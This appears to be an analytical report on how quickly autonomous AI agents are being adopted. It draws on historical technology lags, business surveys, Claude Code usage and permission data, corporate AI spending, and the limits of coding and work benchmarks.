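David and Wright say factories were slow to electrify before the 1920s largely because replacing plants that still worked was unprofitable. An owner with a sound steam engine had to compare the full price of a new plant with only the running cost of the old one. Devine reports that in 1891 electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small users, but large plants could still run more cheaply on steam. Economists often use electrification as an example of firms taking decades to learn how to use a new technology, but David and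 Wright give learning a smaller role.

Electrifying factories became more worthwhile during and after the First World War. Electricity became much cheaper in real terms, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Firms were also investing heavily in new plants, which they could design around electric motors from the start. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

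### Two readings of the same lag

Economists disagree about lags partly because they count the cost of reorganising differently. If a new factory layout costs more than it saves, an owner who keeps the old one isn't being slow. Because viability includes integration cost, much of AT&T's early delay and most of the delay in electrification came before the technology was viable for those firms. Friction is any delay after a technology becomes viable, for example because departments resist the change or a permit takes two years.

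Suppose agents can do a certain job today, but only 5% of firms use them for it. If friction is the cause, most of the other 95% are losing money by waiting. Cheaper agents would increase those losses but wouldn't make the firms adopt much sooner. A forecaster should then look at how long similar firms took to make similar changes, and add that time to the date when agents became worth using.

If agents aren't yet profitable for most firms, the 95% are right to wait, and the forecaster should study prices, success rates, wages and the amount of work each firm has. In the earlier example, a firm needs 1,080 tasks a year to justify connecting an agent, so a firm with 600 should wait. If set-up and maintenance costs halve, the break-even point falls to 540 tasks, and that firm should start at once. As costs fall, agents become profitable for smaller and smaller firms. The number of users then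 rises gradually even if no firm delays, so slow adoption doesn't prove that there is friction.

Faster AI progress also affects the two causes differently. Suppose agents will become worth using for a job in two years and firms will then take three years to reorganise, so deployment is five years away. If AI progress doubles in speed, agents become worth using after one year, but deployment is still four years away. If firms didn't need to reorganise, the wait would have halved from two years to one. Firms can shorten the wait by starting to reorganise before agents are worth using, but they then risk preparing for agents that don't arrive.

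Adoption and earnings data can help show whether cost or friction slowed a technology's spread. If adoption jumps after a price cut, or if large firms adopt long before small ones, cost probably held the others back. If adopters earn far more than similar firms, and those firms still don't adopt, friction is more likely. The earnings comparison can mislead, though, because the firms that adopt first are often better run and might have earned more anyway.

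My reading of the four cases has to allow for friction, because historians can usually find out what prices a firm faced but not what its managers failed to notice.

### Driverless cars

A driverless taxi is probably the closest existing equivalent to an AI agent that works alone with people on call. The car drives itself and requests guidance from a remote worker when its software can't resolve a situation.

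Early forecasts for driverless cars were too optimistic, more so about widespread use than about the first service. In 2012 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public in 2020, three years later than Brin had predicted and only in the Phoenix area. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports winning a bet about autonomous vehicles made in 2010 with a friend, Ryan Avent. Lee had taken the more sceptical side, and the bet came due in March 2026.

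Removing the driver saves money only if each remote worker can look after several cars. Suppose that a driver and a remote worker both cost $30 an hour:

| Cars per remote worker | Cost of remote staff per car per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 |
| 4 | $7.50 |
| 10 | $3.00 |
| 40 | $0.75 |

Going from one car per worker to ten saves $27 an hour, but going to 40 saves only another $2.25. By then, the operator would gain more from cheaper vehicles, cleaning or insurance than from a car that needs help less often.

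Agents that do office work are often still near the top of this table. If review takes 27% as long as the work, as it did in GDPval, one reviewer can keep up with the output of fewer than four professionals, however many agents are running. To get to ten or 40, reviewers would have to stop checking everything and step in only when an agent asks for help. A self-driving car can usually stop and call someone when it can't work out how to proceed, but an agent that has misread a bill may not detect the error and will then carry on.

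Average ratios also don't show the need for spare staff. If each of 1,000 cars needs two minutes of help an hour, about 33 remote workers could handle the average load. But if a power cut turns off the traffic lights and a tenth of the cars get stuck, 100 cars need help at once. Thousands of agents that run on the same model could likewise fail at once because a supplier has redesigned its website.

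The comparison with self-driving taxis probably makes agents look slower to spread than they will be in most jobs. A taxi company has to buy vehicles and get permission to operate in each place, and a single mistake can kill someone. A firm can start an agent on low-stakes work within a day and run a thousand copies if it does well.

### How far do the old cases apply to agents?

Agents differ most from tractors and motors in how fast they improve and how they reach users. Tractor quality took about 35 years to double, and each farmer had to buy a new machine to benefit. METR's time horizons, which aren't comparable to tractor quality, have been doubling every 131 days, and a firm that has already connected an agent to its systems can often switch to a better model without buying any equipment. For many kinds of office work, the wait for an agent good enough to be worth using could be months,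 rather than the years farmers waited for a worthwhile tractor.

However, rapid improvement can also be a reason to wait. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, a tractor costs more to own when people expect better or cheaper ones soon, because its resale value falls faster. A firm rents its AI model, so it avoids this loss on the model, but the work of connecting it can still lose its value. If new tools made the connection in the earlier example obsolete after one year instead of three, the firm would need about 2,400 tasks a year to break even. Some firms that could profit from an agent today may do better to wait until the tools are changing more slowly.

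How much a firm has to change also depends on the job. Feigenbaum and Gross borrow a distinction between "point solutions", which slot into existing work, and "system solutions", which need a new system around them. Software that flags suspicious card payments is a point solution, and banks adopted it fairly quickly. An agent that writes code for a programmer to review is similar, because the programmer's colleagues can keep working as before. An agent that settles insurance claims is closer to a system solution, like the telephone switch. Claims staff also spot fraud, calm angry customers and leave records that auditors and lawyers use later, so the firm has to find another way to do each of these tasks.

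Unlike tractors or motors, agents may be able to do some of this reorganising themselves. A coding agent could rewrite the billing software, convert the old records and test the result. Such help might have saved AT&T years on accounts, directories and wiring plans. AT&T would still have had to persuade the managers of its regional companies, teach millions of people to dial and get regulators to approve new prices.

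New firms can avoid much of this work because they have no old system to replace. Electrification sped up in the 1920s when manufacturers built new plants, and a firm that starts today can likewise design its procedures around agents. Such firms may then take customers from older ones or push them to change. AT&T faced little competition, but Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that more would have helped, because rivals would have split the market and left each company with fewer calls to spread the cost over. They point to cement plants, which are less likely to install efficient kilns when they have more competitors. This problem seems smaller for agents because a small firm can rent the same model as a large one.

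If agents become profitable to use much sooner than earlier technologies did, the slowest part of their spread may be whatever needs agreement from people outside the firm. Suppose an earlier technology took 30 years to spread, 20 because it didn't yet pay and 10 because of negotiations, retraining and changes in the law. If agents got through the first part ten times faster, the total would fall to 12 years. Getting through it a hundred times faster would save less than two more years, unless the negotiations and legal changes sped up as well.

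## How fast are autonomous agents being deployed?

Autonomous agents are spreading quickly in software work and more slowly in most other jobs. About a quarter of US businesses use AI of any kind, often just to write text or look things up. Many programmers no longer approve each step an agent takes, but there is much less evidence that organisations use agents' work without checking it.

### What counts as adoption in a survey

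Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the answers. The share saying yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If use follows an S-shaped curve at this pace and eventually reaches every firm, it will take about nine years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with 15 to 30 years for most earlier technologies that caught on.

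Businesses have also predicted their own use fairly well. In early 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that actual use at the end of June matched those plans. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to use AI within six months. By the start of November, 25% were using it.

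However, a business can truthfully answer yes to the Census question if one employee used a chatbot to edit a letter, so the resulting figure is an upper limit on agent use.

The measured share of firms using AI also depends on how the survey question is worded. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes how the bureau's question changed. Until November 2025, the bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes that September. It then asked about AI used in any business function, and by February about 30% of these firms said yes. If adoption grew between September and February at the pace of the following months, growth would explain only about seven of those 18 percentage points.

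In October 2026, after an executive order, the bureau replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence or SI" in its survey question. The share of businesses saying they use it barely changed, from 24.2% to 25.0%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share saying they don't know has risen to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

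How a survey weights firms affects its adoption figure even more. At the end of 2025, AI adoption among firms was about 18% in the Census Bureau's survey and about 78% in the Atlanta Fed's. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains that the Census Bureau counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a bank with 40,000 staff, while the Atlanta Fed weights firms by headcount. If one team at the bank uses AI, all 40,000 employees count toward the Atlanta Fed's adoption figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux et al., 2026) finds that weighting by employment also raises the Census Bureau's own figure, from 18% to 32%.

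Firms that use AI may use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

### Surveys of agents

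McKinsey runs an annual international survey that asks about agents directly. For Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, an agent is a system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. Their 1,719 respondents gave very different figures depending on what counted as adoption:

| Respondents' organisations | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
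| Revenue of at least $1 billion | Any use of agents, including experiments | 73% |
| Revenue of at least $1 billion | Scaling agents in at least one business function | 40% |
| Smaller revenue | Scaling agents in at least one business function | 22% |
| All | Scaling agents in any one function, such as IT | 12% at most |

Simple arithmetic can produce a gap like the one between 40% and 12%. If a firm has ten departments and each has an independent 5% chance of scaling an agent, there is a 40% chance that at least one is doing so. So 40% of large firms could be scaling agents while 95% of their departments are not.

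The growth since 2025 is more informative, because the survey asked about scaling in both years. The share of large organisations that reported scaling rose from 27% to 40%, while the share of smaller ones hardly changed. However, respondents judged for themselves what "scaling" means, and McKinsey's respondents aren't typical of all firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36% of them work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

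McKinsey's definition covers what an agent can do, so a firm whose staff approve every step would still count. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a VentureBeat survey that comes closer to measuring unattended use. In August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year.

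The 56% figure excludes organisations without autonomous agents and combines current practice with plans, so the share already working this way must be lower. A month earlier, the figure was 75%. The 19-point fall is probably partly due to differences in which organisations replied, but it doesn't support the idea that human approval is quickly disappearing.

The Census Bureau asked firms whether they use AI to take over tasks or to help people do them. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms using AI used it only to help people, and that most of the firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a few. Only about 10% of businesses responded, but that was some 117,000 firms.

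### How long agents run, and who approves their actions

Usage records from the software itself don't depend on what a survey respondent means by "agent". The most detailed public records come from Anthropic and cover its coding agent, Claude Code. They show what one company's customers do, mostly in programming, where agents are most advanced.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how long Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. They lengthened smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Anthropic took this as a sign of a "deployment overhang", meaning that people were giving models less autonomy than the models could handle.

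Anthropic also contrasted these run times with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the five hours is how long the task would take a person. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured on office tasks, an agent would finish such a task in about 35 minutes, so the longest Claude Code runs were already long enough for tasks near the horizon. Those runs were very rare, which fits an overhang, but many programming requests are small and may need only 45 seconds.

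People also supervised less as they gained experience. New users let Claude act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. Some of this difference may arise because people who distrust agents are less likely to keep using them. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

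Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures. A quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. When Claude does ask permission for an action, users agree 97% of the time, but they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This suggests that people think more about the overall direction of the work than about each step.

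In August, Anthropic made automated checking the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. Software reviews each action and blocks risky ones, and the rest need no human approval. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Future records of automatic approval will therefore be a poorer measure of users' trust, because they will include people who simply left the default on.

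A person may still watch an agent that needs no approvals, or check its work afterward. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, leaves research agents running unattended overnight but still pays people to review the finished code changes in the morning. Run times and approval rates don't show how often teams skip this final review.

### What the spending shows

Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The share of US businesses using AI grew by less than half over roughly the same period, so most of the added revenue must have come from customers spending more each, from other countries or from rivals' customers. The total also includes chatbots and every other use of Claude, so it doesn't measure spending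 on agents alone.

Payment records cover more suppliers. Ramp, which handles business expenses, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but the sample consists of Ramp's customers. As Benaich points out, a firm can also use free tools that leave no payment record, or pay for subscriptions that staff rarely use.

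Most of the attention has gone to the heaviest users. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) describes an employee who used more than $150,000 worth of tokens in a month, and research by Ramp that put AI spending by the most enthusiastic adopters at around $7,500 per employee per month. At Nvidia, AI computing for Bryan Catanzaro's research team cost more than the team's pay.

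Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025 and had used up its 2026 budget for AI tools after four months. Huxiu's *Uber工程师过度使用AI编程工具导致4个月耗尽全年预算* (2026) reports that 95% of engineers used AI coding tools every month, at $500 to $2,000 each, and that AI wrote 70% of the code they submitted. In June, Uber limited each employee to $1,500 a month. According to 江瀚视野's *四个月烧光全年AI预算* (2026), the limit applies separately to each coding tool, and employees can ask for more.

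These bills are easier to judge as engineers' time. At the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use, they come to:

| Monthly spending per person | Equivalent hours of an engineer's time |
|---|---|
| Uber's engineers, $500 to $2,000 | 3.5 to 14 |
| Uber's limit per tool, $1,500 | 10 |
| Ramp's keenest adopters, $7,500 | 52 |
| The $150,000 employee | 1,040 |

An engineer who uses an agent every day could plausibly save ten hours a month, so Uber's typical bill may well have paid for itself. Uber went over budget because it misjudged how much its engineers would use the tools, which doesn't mean the tools were a bad buy. The employee with the $150,000 bill would have to add the output of six full-time engineers to justify it. Catanzaro's bill doesn't prove waste, because an agent that costs more than its user is still good value if it more than doubles the user's output.

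### Viability, experiment or waste?

Some of the spending was clearly wasteful, because employers rewarded employees for using AI. Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Employees could therefore gain by running agents on pointless tasks, a practice people called "tokenmaxxing".

Companies then began limiting AI use. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T capped employees' use and Amazon scrapped its leaderboard. In July, *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (ABC News, 2026) described costs rising without a similar rise in productivity. A senior Uber executive had already said that the gains weren't clear enough to justify the spending, and in August Uber's technology chief said that the phase of maximum spending was ending (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber’s tech chief says the AI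 ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending*).

Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 47% in the third quarter, after several of these limits took effect. If most of the spending had been waste, the limits should have cut its sales. Growth was down from about 144% in the second quarter, so the limits may have had some effect, and spending by new customers may have offset cuts by existing ones. But firms that had seen the bills were mostly still using the tools.

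In McKinsey's survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that about 20% of organisations had restricted AI use because of running costs, while 60% expected to invest more in the coming year. Such restrictions on coding agents were about three times as common at the organisations that reported the largest profits from AI. These organisations seem to be hitting their limits because they have found many uses for agents. However, this group had only 92 respondents, who estimated their own gains.

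Evidence of profit is much weaker than evidence of use. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents credited AI with any increase in their organisation's operating profit, the same as a year earlier, even though 80% said it made them personally more productive. Some of the saved time may never have turned into money, as Gallifant and colleagues warned about hospitals. Much of the current spending is therefore still experimental. Firms are paying to find out what agents can do for them and expect to gain later.

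Landymore also argues that AI companies are subsidising token prices and will have to raise them. If so, some uses that are profitable today will stop being profitable. But Fortune reports that Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, about 3% of revenue. If customers had bought the same amount, prices about 3% higher would have covered its operating costs. An increase that small wouldn't change many decisions for firms whose agents cost a few percent of what a person would charge.

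### Personal agents

Consumers can start using an agent with far less preparation than a firm needs. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, without being asked each time. OpenAI launched them for its more expensive plans in September 2026 and opened them to people paying $20 a month on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Meta's competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

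Ten million people is roughly 3% of adults in the two countries. Few of the technologies in the historical studies reached so many people so soon, but a Muse account takes minutes to set up. The figure counts people who tried the agent, so it doesn't show how many came back in the second month or let Muse act without asking first.

A personal agent with a $20 monthly subscription would pay for itself by saving 40 minutes a month for someone who values their free time at $30 an hour. Mistakes are likely to matter more than the price. One unwanted $200 purchase that the user can't return would cost as much as ten months of the subscription, and checking every purchase would use up part of the time saved. Many people may therefore let an agent search and draft long before they let it make purchases.

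### Where use is concentrated

Businesses in some industries are about twice as likely to use AI as the average firm. In the Census survey for early May 2026, the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and 33.9% in finance, compared with 19.8% overall, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Manufacturers, retailers and wholesalers lagged behind. Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. By October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine, according to Willison's averages.

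Agents are further along in technical work. McKinsey's survey respondents most often reported scaling them in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, and technology companies were well ahead of others in using them for software. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. It also found that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub had more than doubled since late 2025.

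Running costs can't explain why software is ahead in adopting agents. Programmers run up the largest bills, but if costs were holding other occupations back, use would be heaviest where agents are cheapest to run. Engineers' high pay makes their bills easier to justify, yet agents are less common among lawyers and doctors, whose time is also expensive.

Integration costs, which burden large organisations less, better explain the differences between firms. Nearly all of the past year's growth in scaling agents came from large organisations. Firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than firms with five to nine. That makes sense for chatbots, which an owner can start using the same day without connecting them to other systems.

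Most of the differences between occupations probably come from how easily people can check the work. Many programming teams already had tests and code review before agents existed. In the Census data, the most common business use of AI is sales and marketing, reported by 52% of firms that use AI. A person can judge a draft advert in seconds and throw it away if it's bad, even though no program can test whether it's good.

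Strategy and business development looks like an exception, since 45% of firms using AI use it there even though nobody can quickly check a business strategy. Health care, where mistakes can be serious, is also slightly above the national average. In both cases, the AI is probably drafting, summarising or searching for someone who still makes the decision. That person would have had to think the matter through anyway, so checking the AI's work adds little cost. Checking becomes a separate expense only when that person is no longer involved in the work.

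Habit seems to affect how closely people watch agents more than whether they start using them. Nearly all of Uber's engineers were using AI tools every month within four months of the company introducing Claude Code, although Uber had encouraged them to. Users give up step-by-step approval more gradually, over hundreds of sessions. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use at younger firms, possibly because these firms have fewer old habits or fewer old systems to connect.

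Agents are also best at software work, so its lead may partly reflect their ability and not just how cheap their output is to check. Forecasters could separate these explanations by finding a job in which someone introduces a reliable automatic check while the models stay the same. If the cost of checking had been the obstacle, agents should spread quickly in that job without a better model.

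## Do benchmarks overstate or understate what agents can be used for?

Benchmarks overstate what agents can be used for in some ways and understate it in others, and which error is larger depends on the task. When software grades the work, scores tend to overstate how much of it a deployer could use without changes. For example, maintainers of open-source software would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a leading benchmark's tests. But most benchmarks test agents working alone, sometimes on small budgets, so scores don't reflect what a deployer could get by spending more or having a person help.

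### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known test of coding agents, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. The agent writes a fix for each problem, which counts as solved if the fixed code passes automated tests. A model that scores 60% therefore seems able to solve 60% of such problems.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) checked whether the projects would accept these fixes. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this,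 METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected changes broke other parts of the project or had bugs that the tests didn't catch. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a gap that size takes nearly a year to close. Both horizons are rough estimates because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

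The gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance would delay deployment by a fixed amount if it stayed constant, and by more each year if it grew. There's little evidence that it is growing. Acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but most of that difference disappears when METR counts only models that were the best available at release.

A rejected change can still be useful. If the only problem is a badly named function, the maintainer can fix it in a minute or two. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of the rejections. The models are also old by now. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, they grew about ninefold in the 14 months after Sonnet 4.5 came out.

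### A benchmark that grades like a maintainer

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the question that METR had put to maintainers. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, much of it deciding which requirements a change must meet for them to accept it. A solution that fails any of these requirements scores zero. Otherwise, its score also depends on less important criteria, such as readability.

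One task asks for a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer counted this as a reason to reject the model's code.

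In June 2026 Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. It scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. That works out to roughly 55% on the middle 50 and 87% on the easiest 50. Opus 4.8 can therefore look nearly useless or nearly ready depending on the tasks considered, and a firm's everyday maintenance may be more like the easiest third.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The benchmark had changed since June, so the rise from 13.4% doesn't measure how much the models improved. The 49.1% score may understate how many of Fable 5.2's changes maintainers would accept. Under the original scoring rules, an acceptable change with small blemishes gets less than full marks, so the share of acceptable changes is at least as high as the score.

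FrontierCode can also be stricter than a deployer needs. Thousands of people may rely on a well-known open-source project for years, and its maintainers have to support every change. But a firm that wants a script to tidy one spreadsheet may not care how it prints warnings.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animations, architectural plans and video games. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, published it in October 2025. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the 240 projects.

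The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average. GPT-5, one of the models tested, had a METR time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on METR's curve such an agent would finish a 29-hour task about 7% of the time. The length of the projects therefore explains much of the low scores, but not all, because many projects were much shorter than the average. Many also called for video, sound or three-dimensional models, which agents of the time handled badly and often couldn't check.

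Every model in that first round is now more than a year old, so 2.5% is a poor guide to what agents can do today. The test is still useful because it shows that success at one kind of computer work doesn't guarantee success at another. In late 2025, agents that could fix real software bugs failed at nearly all of the test's tasks, even though people do both kinds of work alone at a computer.

### Where judgement is needed

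By November 2026, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation, according to Kinniment and colleagues. The models did worse on tasks where somebody has to judge the quality of the result. Newsroom America reports that they failed to design an AI evaluation that METR's staff found useful and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

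The models are also improving at this kind of work. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This can be consistent with the staff's verdict, since a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be one a researcher would want to run.

The lag is partly due to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well if a program can mark each attempt in seconds. It's much harder if an expert needs an afternoon to judge each one, or if nobody will know for months whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI found that AI progress clearly accelerated on several measures around 2024, but warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

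Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a program can mark, for much the same reason. The tasks that are easiest to test are therefore often the ones developers can most easily train models to do, so scores on them will tend to overstate what agents can do. Nobody yet has a reliable doubling time for tasks that are hard to verify, and Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

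### Agents on OpenAI's own work

Records from inside AI companies show how agents do on tasks that employees needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave such figures for the company's researchers in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A single average for "AI research" would be misleading for both kinds of work.

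OpenAI had announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the 46%, because an agent that sometimes finishes a three-day task with a researcher's guidance can still fail most three-hour tasks when it works alone.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such records discredit forecasts based on METR's time horizons. Naam estimated the time horizons that METR's method would give for the models OpenAI and Google use internally, and compared them with the models' performance on the companies' own tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimated METR horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's tasks and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's.

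Naam also gives a ratio of 133 between an estimated 26.7-hour horizon for the best model anywhere and OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes. The 26.7-hour estimate looks too high, since METR's November measurements imply an 80% horizon of about 4.5 to 6.8 hours for the best public models. The gap would then be 22- to 34-fold, which is still very large but closer to Naam's like-for-like comparison.

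Some of the gap may come from tasks that no agent could have done, for example because it lacked a password or the request made no sense. Naam discusses this objection, and a small number of such tasks can greatly shorten an agent's measured horizon. On METR's curve with β at 1, an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible whatever their length, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. It can do that only on tasks a sixteenth as long as its original 50% horizon, so its 80% horizon falls to a quarter of what it was, even though the agent is just as capable.

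OpenAI's figures show a somewhat similar pattern. Its agents complete nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, but reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, roughly 14 times shorter. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon is only four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, while in the example with 15% impossible tasks it would be about 11 times shorter. If impossible tasks are part of the reason for OpenAI's larger gap, the company could narrow it without a better model by giving its agents more access and clearer instructions. Employees may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

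Naam's claim about speed matters more for forecasts than the size of the gap. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. Getting from 12 minutes to an eight-hour working day takes a little over five doublings. That's just under two years at METR's rate, but nearly four if doublings on real work take twice as long. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which rate is right.

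### How benchmark tasks differ from jobs

METR's own researchers list several ways in which their original tasks were easier than real work, and Witkin's critique, *Against the METR graph*, begins with these. A program graded every task, nothing in the environment changed unless the agent changed it, and the agent never had to deal with anyone else. METR also scored its longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks.

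The messiness result is a good reason to expect lower success on real work, but it doesn't justify ignoring the trend. The models in that comparison date from early 2025 or before, and Kwa and colleagues found that they were improving on the messier tasks about as fast as on the cleaner ones. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the benchmark gives almost no information about whether AI will replace workers.

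Witkin objects most strongly to METR's measurements of how long the tasks take humans. By Witkin's estimate, METR had about three measurements per task, mostly from people its staff knew. It paid these people by the hour, which may have encouraged them to work slowly despite bonuses for speed. Witkin also notes that some of the tasks may have been in the models' training data. About a third of the task families Witkin could identify had published solutions. A model that had memorised some of these solutions would seem more capable than it was, and the effect would be uneven across task lengths, so it could distort the trend in measured capability as well as the level.

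The kind of work may matter even more than its messiness. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, estimated horizons on nine other benchmarks. Models could do science questions, competition mathematics and programming tasks that take people between 50 minutes and a little over three hours. When they had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Horizons in both groups were growing at similar rates, which put computer use about two years behind. The self-driving horizon grew far more slowly, doubling in about 20 months.

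A forecaster who used the software horizon for a job that is mostly clicking through old office programs could therefore have been two years too early. But that figure is now well over a year old, and in some cases the lag may reflect poor tools more than poor models. In one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks contributed to 75% of the failures its designers examined. If the program allows it, connecting the agent directly to the program's data avoids the clicking altogether.

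Most jobs also include work that none of these benchmarks cover. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, and that its nine benchmarks barely test the main skills of either.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) suggests two questions for classifying a job. One is whether the work ends when the agent delivers something. In a test of phone use, an agent completes a messaging task once the phone's database shows the right message. A human assistant who sends that message at work still has to notice if nobody replies and decide whether to call. The other is how much the agent has to find out for itself. A benchmark usually supplies the relevant files, while an employee may first have to learn that last year's figures are wrong and that only one colleague knows why.

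Most coding benchmarks are at the easy end on the first question, because the work ends when the agent submits its code. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, for example, describes a test in which the agent works alone on a single issue. A maintainer of the same project also decides which issues are worth fixing and deals with complaints afterwards.

### What benchmarks miss on the low side

Tests can mark good work as wrong. OpenAI explains that the tests in coding benchmarks are often based on one particular fix, so they can reject another that works just as well, for example because an error message is worded differently. How often this happens depends on the benchmark. When METR had maintainers review SWE-bench changes that had failed the tests, the maintainers found a valid change for only one of 27 issues. This suggests that strict tests lower scores much less than lenient tests raise them.

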